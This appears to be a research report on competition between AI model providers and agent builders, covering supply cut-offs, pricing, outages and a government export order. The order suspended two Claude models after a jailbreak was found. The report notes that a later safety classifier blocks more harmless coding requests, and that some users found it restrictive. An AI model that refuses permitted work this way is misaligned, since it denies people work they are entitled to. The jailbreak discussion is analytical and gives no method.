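An agent builder that cannot easily switch models must accept its provider's decisions, and that provider is often also a competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models to companies that make coding agents, and also sell their own coding agents. Economists call this vertical integration, which means that one company owns successive layers of a product, in this case the model and an agent that runs on it.

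A provider that also sells its own agent has conflicting incentives toward a successful builder, which buys a lot of tokens but also wins customers the provider could have had. Suppose a builder's agent uses $60 of tokens per customer each month at API prices, and those tokens cost the provider $20 to produce. The provider's own agent uses just as many tokens and sells for a flat $50 a month. The builder must charge at least $60 to cover its token bill, so it cannot match the provider's price without losing money. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. A common test is whether the provider's agent would still make money if it had to pay the API price, and in this example it would lose $10 per customer each month.

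The provider isn't obviously better off, though. It earns $40 a month from each of the builder's customers and only $30 from each of its own, so it loses $10 a month for every customer who switches from the builder to the provider. To make the low price worthwhile, it has to win customers from rival providers or expect to charge more later.

### Prices and usage limits

The best-documented dispute over pricing concerns Claude subscriptions, which provide a usage allowance for a flat monthly fee. Some subscribers were using that allowance through other companies' scaffolds, such as the open-source coding agent OpenCode, until Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*, OpenCode and similar tools had been identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.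 Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar said the main problem was technical instability, because the tools introduced bugs that Anthropic could not diagnose. Builders could still pay by the token through the API.

On April 4, Anthropic went further and stopped letting subscribers use their allowance in any outside scaffold, starting with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. It offered them pay-as-you-go billing instead, according to a customer email that a subscriber posted in *Tell HN*. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst who had been using OpenClaw every day on a Claude Max plan put the new cost at $25 to $50 a day. That is $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, compared with $100 or $200 a month for a Max plan.

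Anthropic said it was short of capacity and had to put its core products first. OpenClaw's creator, who had by then joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed scaffold and then locking out the open-source one. Anthropic did not answer that charge directly, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents*.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible but incomplete. A flat fee works because most people don't use everything they have paid for, whereas an agent that runs all night does. But Claude Code is also an agent, and the subscription still covered it. Anthropic can at least change Claude Code, but not OpenClaw, if it wastes tokens. Still, subscribers could then do the same work much more cheaply with Anthropic's agent than with someone else's.

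In May, Anthropic partly retreated by giving subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside scaffolds, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Many users were still angry, some said they were moving to OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two months of Codex free. In February, Google had also blocked some Gemini subscribers who used OpenClaw, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline on a personal blog.

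### Windsurf loses its direct supply of Claude

A provider can also stop selling to a customer. In June 2025, Varun Mohan, then chief executive of the coding agent company Windsurf, announced that Anthropic had sharply cut the company's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at short notice. Mohan said in *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models* that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

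Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the expected purchase was the main reason, and told Zeff (2025), in *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf*, that selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports. The two explanations are compatible, since a provider short of capacity will probably drop the customer it expects to lose anyway.

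Windsurf could still buy Claude from other companies that hosted it, if it could find enough capacity. Meanwhile, it removed free users' direct access to the affected models and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*. Windsurf had already gone without Claude 4 when Anthropic launched it that May, while Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot all seemed to have it from the first day. A model's lead rarely lasts long, so even a short delay uses up much of the time when the model is most valuable to a builder.

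Windsurf had lost its supply of Claude over OpenAI's plan to buy the company, but the purchase fell through in July. Cognition, the company behind Devin, bought Windsurf instead and announced that Claude was fully available in it again.

### Cursor trains its own models, then loses OpenAI's

Cursor had been trying to reduce its dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI. It bought their models while competing with them, and their cheap flat-rate plans left it little room to set its own prices, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*. In March 2026, Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 at $0.50 per million input tokens, compared with $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $2.50 for GPT-5.4. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, between Claude's 58.2 and GPT's 63.9.

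When Cursor launched Composer 2, it did not mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It confirmed this after users noticed references to Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. Moonshot cannot withdraw weights that Cursor has already downloaded, so Cursor was much safer from a cut-off than it had been with a closed model.

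Training a much larger model from scratch takes far more computing power, which Cursor got by selling itself. In June, SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares, and the sale closed in August. Cursor (2026) told customers it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips, and promised more capable models at lower cost.

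OpenAI gave notice two weeks later, on August 28. It proposed to stop supplying Cursor with models on November 12 and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime, including the forthcoming Astra (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service.

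Musk replied, "I couldn't care less." Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). He also said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5 percent of Cursor's AI traffic (Gear Live, 2026). Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

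After the cut-off, developers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor by entering their own API key, connecting through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, or installing OpenAI's Codex extension. But according to OpenAI's instructions for Cursor users, a personal key works only for chat and agent sessions on the user's own computer. It does not cover Cursor's cloud agents, scheduled automations or automatic choice of model. A team that ran its agents in Cursor's cloud would have to use another model or another product.

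### Terms against building a rival

OpenAI's complaint about xAI concerned distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that coding agents make this easier because their records contain long runs of planning, tool use and debugging, which are excellent training material for a competing model. IDC notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic has restricted rivals, including xAI, for similar reasons.

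Providers have a fair case for such terms, because they would have trouble recovering the billions they spent on research if customers could copy a model's skills for the price of its tokens. But the terms also stop a builder from using the records of its own agent's work to train a replacement for the model that produced them. A builder that wants to become independent has to start from scratch or from someone else's open weights, as Cursor did.

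### Retiring old versions

Providers routinely retire old models, and builders then have to switch even if the old model still suits them. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but as little as two weeks for previews. It can shorten any of these periods over safety or compliance concerns. OpenAI has scheduled the original version of GPT-5 for removal from its API on December 11, 2026, only 11 months after HubSpot moved its Breeze Studio agents to GPT-5.

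OpenAI is also closing some of the tools around its models. Its Evals platform, where builders can test how well a model does their work, is scheduled to shut down on November 30, less than two weeks before the original GPT-5 does. Builders that keep their tests there have to move them just when they need them to check the replacement model. OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning too, which lets customers train its models further for their own purposes. Even existing customers cannot start new training jobs after January 6, 2027.

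Keeping old models running uses scarce chips, and OpenAI recommends a replacement for nearly every model it removes, so retiring them probably has little to do with weakening competitors. It still gives a provider's own agent team an advantage, because the team can learn about a change before outsiders do and can influence the next model.

### Are providers shutting builders out?

Foreclosure means using control over an input to shut out competitors who need it. A charge of foreclosure against a model provider holds only if the provider has market power, the agent builder has no close substitute for the provider's model, and the provider gains more by weakening the builder than it loses in API sales.

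The concentration figures seem to support the first premise, but three large providers can still compete hard, as they do for coding agents. After Anthropic blocked OpenCode from using Claude subscriptions, OpenCode worked with OpenAI to quickly release a version that accepted ChatGPT plans, according to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026). Anthropic made Cursor a similar offer of help. IDC suspects that Anthropic was generous partly because it gets computing power from SpaceX, and contrasts this with Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf. Rival providers might be less eager to help a small builder that has no chips to offer.

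Some builders have closer substitutes than others. If Truell's figure is right, Cursor hardly needed OpenAI. But Truell had every reason to play down the loss, and if "AI traffic" includes autocomplete, which always runs on Cursor's own models, OpenAI's share of the agent's work was higher than 5 percent. Windsurf had more trouble because many of its users specifically wanted Claude. Anthropic damaged Windsurf's product, but the company stayed in business by using Gemini and getting Claude from other hosts. Smaller builders are more exposed because their switching costs are higher relative to their income. Few of them can train a model as Cursor did, since that depends largely on access to chips, as IDC had observed in June.

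The third premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Cutting a builder off pays, in the short run, only if

share of its customers who switch to the provider's agent × profit on each > lost API profit on each customer

If a provider earns $40 per customer from the API and would earn $80 from its own agent, refusing to sell to a builder is profitable only if more than half of the builder's customers switch to the provider's agent. If that agent would earn only $30, as in the earlier example, refusing would lose money even if every customer switched. Customers of a product like Cursor can also stay and pick Claude from a menu, which reduces the share who switch. IDC nonetheless thinks the withdrawal strengthens Codex, and that OpenAI is willing to give up revenue for control over how its best models reach developers.

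The formula leaves out another possible gain to the provider, which is keeping its models away from a competitor. Windsurf and Cursor both lost supply because of an owner, or expected owner, that trained competing models. Keeping Claude away from OpenAI, or GPT away from xAI, may be worth far more to a provider than a few extra subscriptions. The two cases suggest that a builder risks losing some of its models if it sells itself to a model developer, which makes it worth less to the companies most likely to want it. Neither case shows a provider cutting off an independent builder just because its agent was too good.

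The cases give only weak support to the claim that providers refuse to supply independent builders in order to drive them out of business. The pricing complaint is stronger, because independent builders pay by the token while the provider's own agent is included in a subscription. Builders of coding agents also have more alternatives and more vocal customers than builders in the rest of the market, so these cases may understate providers' power elsewhere.

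Capable models keep getting cheaper. Cursor's Composer 2.5 matched Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on some benchmarks and cost less than a dollar per task, compared with up to $11 for its competitors, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. This helps builders whose customers will accept a less famous model. But a margin squeeze is still possible, because it depends on the gap between what a provider charges builders and what it charges for its own agent, and that gap can widen while both prices fall.

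Vertical integration can also make agents better. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in a simulation of its own scaffold, with the same tools, and rewarded the model for brief and elegant work as well as success. A model trained with the tools it will use should make fewer mistakes with them. Forbidding providers to sell agents would sacrifice this benefit, but requiring them to offer builders the same prices and release dates would not.

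### Whose side is the agent on?

Like providers and builders, the person using an agent has interests. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agent by whom they serve. A platform agent acts for the company that controls it, usually a large online platform or an AI company that wants to become one. An agent advocate acts only for its user, much as a lawyer acts for a client.

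A platform agent asked to buy a washing machine might favour shops that pay a commission to the company that owns it. The buyer is unlikely to notice, having delegated the task to avoid comparing machines. Online shops already steer customers, but a customer can still look elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to check alternatives less as agents improve. They also expect platform agents to accumulate detailed personal knowledge of their users over years of conversations. This would make users easier to manipulate, and it would also discourage them from switching, because a new agent would start without that knowledge.

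According to a May 2025 paper, platform agents, which big companies control, are the likely outcome if nobody intervenes, because those companies already have the users, the data and billions of dollars of investment to recover. A small company could build an agent advocate, which acts for the user, on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the paper calls this "too fragile a foundation" because the provider might change its strategy. In June 2025, Windsurf lost its direct supply of Claude.

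Kapoor and colleagues' main remedy is public support for open-weight models and the computing to run them. Regulators would also stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and might require platforms to provide APIs for authorised agents. Agents would carry credentials identifying who is responsible for them, and independent clearinghouses would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest using antitrust law to limit vertical integration.

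Kapoor and colleagues discuss several objections to agent advocates. Many people may prefer platform agents because they are convenient. A company that makes agent advocates has the same profit motive as any other and may start taking commissions once it has enough users. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have mostly failed. They reply that agents give challengers a better chance than before, because an agent can gather a user's feeds from several platforms, or connect people who use different messaging services, without waiting for the platforms to cooperate.

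The objection about profit seems the most serious. An open-weight model protects the builder from its provider but does little to protect the user from the builder. A shopping agent running on open weights can take commissions as easily as one running on GPT, while an independent agent running on Claude can be loyal to its users and still lose access to the model if Anthropic stops supplying it. Users would need a separate assurance, such as a legal duty of loyalty or a ban on undisclosed commissions.

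### What competition authorities have done

Competition law gives builders limited help, and less in the United States than in Europe. American companies can generally choose their customers, and in the 2009 *linkLine* case the Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to supply a rival is not liable just for squeezing that rival's margins. EU law treats a margin squeeze by a dominant company as an abuse in its own right. In a February 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company may have to admit a rival's app to a platform it has opened to outsiders, even if the app could survive without that access. A model API looks somewhat like such a platform. But the builder would first have to show that its provider was dominant, which is difficult when two other providers are competing for the builder's business.

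By the start of 2026, authorities had paid more attention to the providers' investors and to existing platforms than to the supply of models to agent builders. In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that the partnerships tying OpenAI and Anthropic to Microsoft, Amazon and Google could restrict other companies' access to computing and talent. That September, a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app as part of the remedy for its illegal search monopoly.

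The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Meta's plan to keep other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp. The plan resembles the blocking that Kapoor and colleagues feared, except that in the WhatsApp case the AI companies are the ones seeking access. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law. In October 2025 it gave Google's search business a status that lets the regulator impose special rules on that business, but it left out the Gemini assistant.

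The Cursor dispute seems like a good test of whether a provider can withdraw its models from a competitor's agent, but neither Shah and Kalia's report nor IDC's analysis mentions a complaint to any competition authority. Cursor responded first by negotiating. A builder that still needs models from the other providers may also be reluctant to become known for suing one.

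## How does an outage at one provider spread to the agents that use it?

Model providers' services fail fairly often, though providers rarely cut off a builder on purpose. GitLab, which sells software for writing and managing code, passes its customers' AI requests through a gateway to outside models. On September 10, 2025, an outage at Anthropic pushed the gateway's error rate to 17.66 percent, according to GitLab's *Error rate SLO violation for anthropic model inferences in ai-gateway* (2025). GitLab's alert cleared once Anthropic recovered.

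That error rate would annoy people using a chatbot, but it would stop many agents from finishing their work, because a long task needs many calls to succeed. A task that needs 20 calls would succeed only about 2 percent of the time. Scaffolds therefore normally retry failed calls. Three retries per call would raise the 20-call task's chance of success to 98 percent if each attempt were independent. In a real outage the attempts often aren't independent, because the fault that made the first one fail is still there a second later.

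### How retries make an outage worse

Retries also add traffic. At GitLab's error rate, allowing three retries per call would add only about 21 percent more requests. But if every request fails, each call becomes four requests, so traffic quadruples when the provider has the least capacity to handle it. Retrying at more than one layer of software can multiply this further. If the scaffold makes four attempts and a gateway beneath it makes four for each of those, one call becomes 16 requests.

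Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes how retries prolonged a fault in its cloud on May 29. Service had begun to recover when retry traffic overloaded the system and the fault came back. Engineers had to find the source of the retries and move it to separate machines. Customers got normal service back almost four and a half hours after the first signs of recovery.

Misleading error messages make it harder for a scaffold to react sensibly. On June 2, an internal OpenAI service kept opening connections to a system that several products shared, and used up that system's capacity. OpenAI (2026) reported that API responses took longer to start, while Codex requests returned error 429, which normally means that a customer has sent too many requests. An agent that gets this error will usually wait and try again, but here the customer had not sent too many requests, and a short wait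 would not have helped.

A well-designed scaffold waits longer after each failure, adds a random delay so that thousands of agents don't all retry at once, and stops calling for a while if the failures continue. Providers need similar controls inside their own systems. During cloud maintenance on July 19, OpenAI lost one copy of a database behind its identity service, and the remaining capacity in that region could not handle the load. The failures spread to other services, and too little traffic moved to healthy regions automatically, so engineers redirected more by hand. OpenAI (2026) promised better retry controls afterwards.

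### Half-finished tasks

An interrupted agent, unlike a chatbot, can leave records half changed. Suppose an online shop's agent handles a return by refunding the customer, adding the item back to the stock list and then closing the order. If the provider fails just after the refund, the stock list will be wrong and the order will still look open. If the scaffold then restarts the task from the beginning, the agent may see an open order and refund the customer again.

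Repeating a call to the model is mostly harmless because the model only outputs text, but repeating a tool call can cost money, for example by making a payment twice. Many payment systems guard against this by attaching a unique key to each request, so that a second copy has no effect. But a restarted agent may create a new request, with a new key, unless the builder has tied the key to the order. Databases have a stronger protection called a transaction, in which either all of a group of changes take effect or none do, but it rarely extends across a payment company, a warehouse and a shop that each run their own systems.

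The damage from an interruption depends a lot on the builder. The scaffold usually keeps running while the model is unavailable, so it can save a record of every completed step and resume from there. Without such a record, staff have to check each task by hand. An outage interrupts all of a builder's agents at once, so a shop with 2,000 returns in progress could have 2,000 orders to check.

### When the traffic moves to a rival

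Builders with a backup provider can send their requests there during an outage, and people using chatbots can open a rival's website. Concentration makes this extra traffic harder for the rivals to absorb. If one of three equal providers fails and half of its traffic moves to the other two, each gets 25 percent more traffic. With 20 equal providers, the other 19 would each get less than 3 percent more. Agents could also switch providers faster than people, since software can redirect thousands of them within seconds.

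Too much traffic on too little capacity causes outages. OpenAI once accidentally sent a much larger share of its web traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity, and ChatGPT users had trouble loading the site or signing in for about 40 minutes. Claude also failed under a surge in demand while many people were choosing it over ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*, though an OpenAI outage was not the reason they chose it.

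There is less evidence that an outage at one provider has caused an outage at another. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes a morning in June 2024 when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had problems, with Claude and Perplexity recovering sooner. People switching from ChatGPT could have overloaded the other two, but a fault in internet infrastructure that all three used could also have caused the problems.

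### What user reports can show

Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report service problems, studied 3.72 million US user reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services from January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Ookla counted a day of marked disruption whenever a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

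Claude's 39 days are those when reports reached ten times its median, not necessarily days when it was down. Ookla calculated each median over all 471 days, and Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 195 days in. If all of those early days were quieter than every later day, Claude's median day was quieter than about 85 percent of the later days, which made it easier for them to count as disruptions. ChatGPT drew about 68,000 reports on December 2, 2025, and had four of the five largest days of any AI service, but its usual volume was so high that few days reached ten times its median.

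Claude still had a reliability problem. The Claude API was available about 99.05 percent of the time over the 90 days to late April, or down for roughly 20 hours, according to Anthropic figures cited in Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). Its availability had improved by early September. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the providers' own 90-day figures as 99.5 percent for Claude's API, or about 11 hours of downtime, and 99.94 percent for OpenAI's APIs, or about 1.3 hours.

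User reports are fast and don't depend on the provider admitting a problem. But they don't measure uptime or the length of an outage, as nocode.tech points out, and complaints tend to rise as a service gains users. They are probably a worse guide to outages affecting agents than to those affecting chatbots, because a customer whose return doesn't go through will blame the shop, and nobody may be watching an agent that stalls overnight.

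Providers' uptime figures can understate outages. OpenAI's status page listed 100 percent uptime for Codex over the 90 days to early September, although the company's incident reports describe failed Codex requests on several days in July. OpenAI and Anthropic both average their figures across many models and types of customer, so an agent that relies on one model can get much less reliable service in a given week than the percentage suggests.

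### September 3, 2026

On the morning of Thursday, September 3, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. The times in the table are in Pacific Time and come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported by Notebookcheck, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

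| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:00 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | Fix at 8:17, declared resolved at 9:55 | A routing error |

According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, some people also reported trouble with Gemini, but Google never confirmed an outage and its cloud status history had no matching event. OpenAI's outage officially affected ChatGPT and Codex, so developers using its API may have had no trouble.

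When Grok and Claude failed, at least one agent builder had an outage too. 9to5Google reported that Cursor, which SpaceX had bought the month before, confirmed that those failures caused its outage. Cursor was affected even though it offered models from several companies as well as its own.

The problems at Claude and Grok might well have had a common cause. They began within minutes of each other, and Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer is now called, also apologised to its "impacted compute partners". But it did not name them, and Anthropic has not linked its outage to Memphis.

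The case for including OpenAI is weaker. Its trouble started more than an hour later, and the company gave a different explanation. Some people blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Azure's status history. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports speculation that people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. A surge might conceivably have helped trigger a routing error, but nobody has shown that it did. OpenAI also logged 60 incidents in the 65 days to September 3, so one could easily have fallen on the same morning by chance, though most were probably smaller.

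### How much does a second provider help?

A provider that is available 99.5 percent of the time is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If two such providers fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes. This is the usual argument for having a backup.

The 13 minutes depend entirely on independence. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several components that people had counted as independent. If *u* is the share of time each provider is down, and *c* is the share of that downtime with a common cause, then both are down for approximately this share of the year:

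*cu* + ((1 − *c*)*u*)²

If *u* is 0.005 and *c* is 0.1, the first term is about 4.4 hours and the second is about 11 minutes, for a total of about 4.6 hours.

| Share of each provider's downtime with a common cause | Time both are down in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1 percent | 39 minutes |
| 10 percent | 4.6 hours |
| 50 percent | 22 hours |
| All of it | 44 hours |

Even at 10 percent, the second provider removes about nine-tenths of the downtime, so it is well worth having if the agent can switch to it quickly and work properly on the other model. A third provider adds much less. Three independent providers would all be down at the same time for about four seconds a year, but if the same events disable all three, the 4.4 hours remain.

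If Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were each up 99.5 percent of the time and failed independently, all three would be down at once for about four seconds a year. On September 3, all three had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, more than 500 years' worth of such overlap. The comparison is rough, because status pages count partial outages inconsistently and Grok may be less reliable than 99.5 percent. It still suggests that at least two of the three failures were connected, most likely those of Claude and Grok.

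Other incidents have clearer common causes. On July 23, a maintenance error removed network routes in Azure's West US region, and thousands of people reported problems with Microsoft services including Copilot, according to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026). OpenAI (2026) blamed a maintenance error at an unnamed infrastructure provider for problems with ChatGPT, Codex and its API that day. Those problems lasted almost seven hours, with a partial recovery in between. They began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific Time, the same minute that Petri's *Microsoft: West US Azure Outage Was Caused By Network Maintenance Error* gives for the start of Azure's outage. The provider was almost certainly Microsoft, and a company using Copilot as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both.

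Products from one company can fail together if they share a login system. Two days after the Azure failure, a faulty configuration update disrupted authentication for ChatGPT, Codex and the API, OpenAI (2026) reported. Engineers reversed the update, but an automated system then reinstalled it and caused a second outage. Moving work from Codex to an agent built on OpenAI's API would not have reliably avoided the disruption.

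Running the same model in several places doesn't always protect agents from an outage. In March, GPT-5.2 on Azure had problems in seven regions for about 20 hours, according to Microsoft. Spare machines in another region protect against a local power cut, but not against a fault that affects the model's service everywhere or a government order to switch the model off.

Two providers with separate owners and separate models may still depend on the same data centre. A builder can reduce such overlaps only if it knows about them, and providers often don't disclose which clouds and data centres each service needs. Forrester analyst Charlie Dai told ITPro that companies cannot accurately assess their exposure when several providers fail together without a clear explanation.

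## What happened when a government order took two models offline?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days, about ten times the annual downtime of a provider with 99.5 percent availability.

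Anthropic had released both models three days earlier, on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to a small number of trusted partners, who could use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, which is why officials cared so much about Fable 5's safeguards.

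### What the order required

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. The government did not publish it, and accounts of it differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an instruction to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* instead describes a requirement that Anthropic get a licence from the Commerce Department before exporting the models or transferring them to foreign persons within the United States, with penalties for doing so without one.

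The account that describes a licence requirement is probably more exact. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the department wrote that "a license will no longer be required" when it eased the rules for some Mythos 5 users two weeks later. But a company that needs a licence and doesn't have one must stop, so the letter was in effect a ban as soon as it arrived.

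On either account, the order left Americans free to use both models. Anthropic cut Americans off too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but it is hard to see what else Anthropic could have done that evening. Agents made checking nationality harder, because a provider that offers a model through an API deals with the builder and often cannot tell who is using the builder's product. Even a perfect check on Anthropic's direct customers could have missed a French shopper using an American company's agent.

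### When the models came back

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A few trusted partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | US organisations that the government approved |
| July 1 | Users worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms, with cloud platforms soon after | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding more |

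The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, the day before Fable 5 returned. Some outlets reported that Fable 5 had returned in mid-June with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions withdrew that claim in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5 Suspended US Export Controls* (2026), noting that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on June 22. Anthropic's timeline doesn't include a mid-June return either. Mythos 5 returned to selected users first, but Fable 5 returned to users of every nationality at the same time, apart from the short wait for cloud customers.

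S&P Global (2026) calls the outcome a partial reversal, perhaps because Mythos 5 remained hard to get. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 from the start, though, so limited access in July doesn't mean the export controls were still in force.

### Was the order justified?

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, that worked on Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to Reddie. Amazon is one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers.

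*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak could help someone make a working cyber weapon, and that the government resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the models needed to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This argument for a delay doesn't depend entirely on how serious the jailbreak was, because defenders would benefit from even a short head start if a model as capable as Mythos 5 might become available to attackers.

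Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had produced only minor findings, which other public models could match. It later reported that several of those models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results in its tests. If so, switching off Fable 5 took little capability away from attackers. Anthropic also argued that no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every provider would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

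Anthropic seems to have the stronger argument about this jailbreak, although most of the evidence comes from its own tests. Those tests are less reassuring about undiscovered jailbreaks. Anthropic said testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expected someone eventually would. It also says the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong, which makes the emergency harder to explain.

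Anthropic gave the government a fix by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from some users that Fable 5 had become more restrictive. A coding agent built on Fable 5 in June could therefore behave differently in July.

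### Does export law cover a model that stays at home?

Export controls usually apply to something that crosses a border, such as a machine or a file of technical drawings. When someone in Paris uses Claude, the model typically stays on a server in the United States, and only requests and answers cross the border. The main legal question is whether that counts as exporting the model.

The Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which it regulates technology as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a French engineer in a California office counts as exporting it to France. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

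Rozenshtein points out that the answer depends on what the department was controlling. The model's weights, or trained parameters, are the easiest fit because they are technology in the ordinary sense. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees who are not permanent residents of the United States, possibly including people the company needed to fix the safeguards.

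The department could instead have been controlling what the model writes. The rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. Instructions for making such a tool might well qualify as technology, but a refund notice written by a shop's agent would not. To block all foreign use on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the two kinds of output, which is disputed.

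The broadest reading is that using a hosted model is itself an export. American export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software, and in January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend them to remote access. The bill suggests that existing law doesn't cover remote access, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export law to control mere usage.

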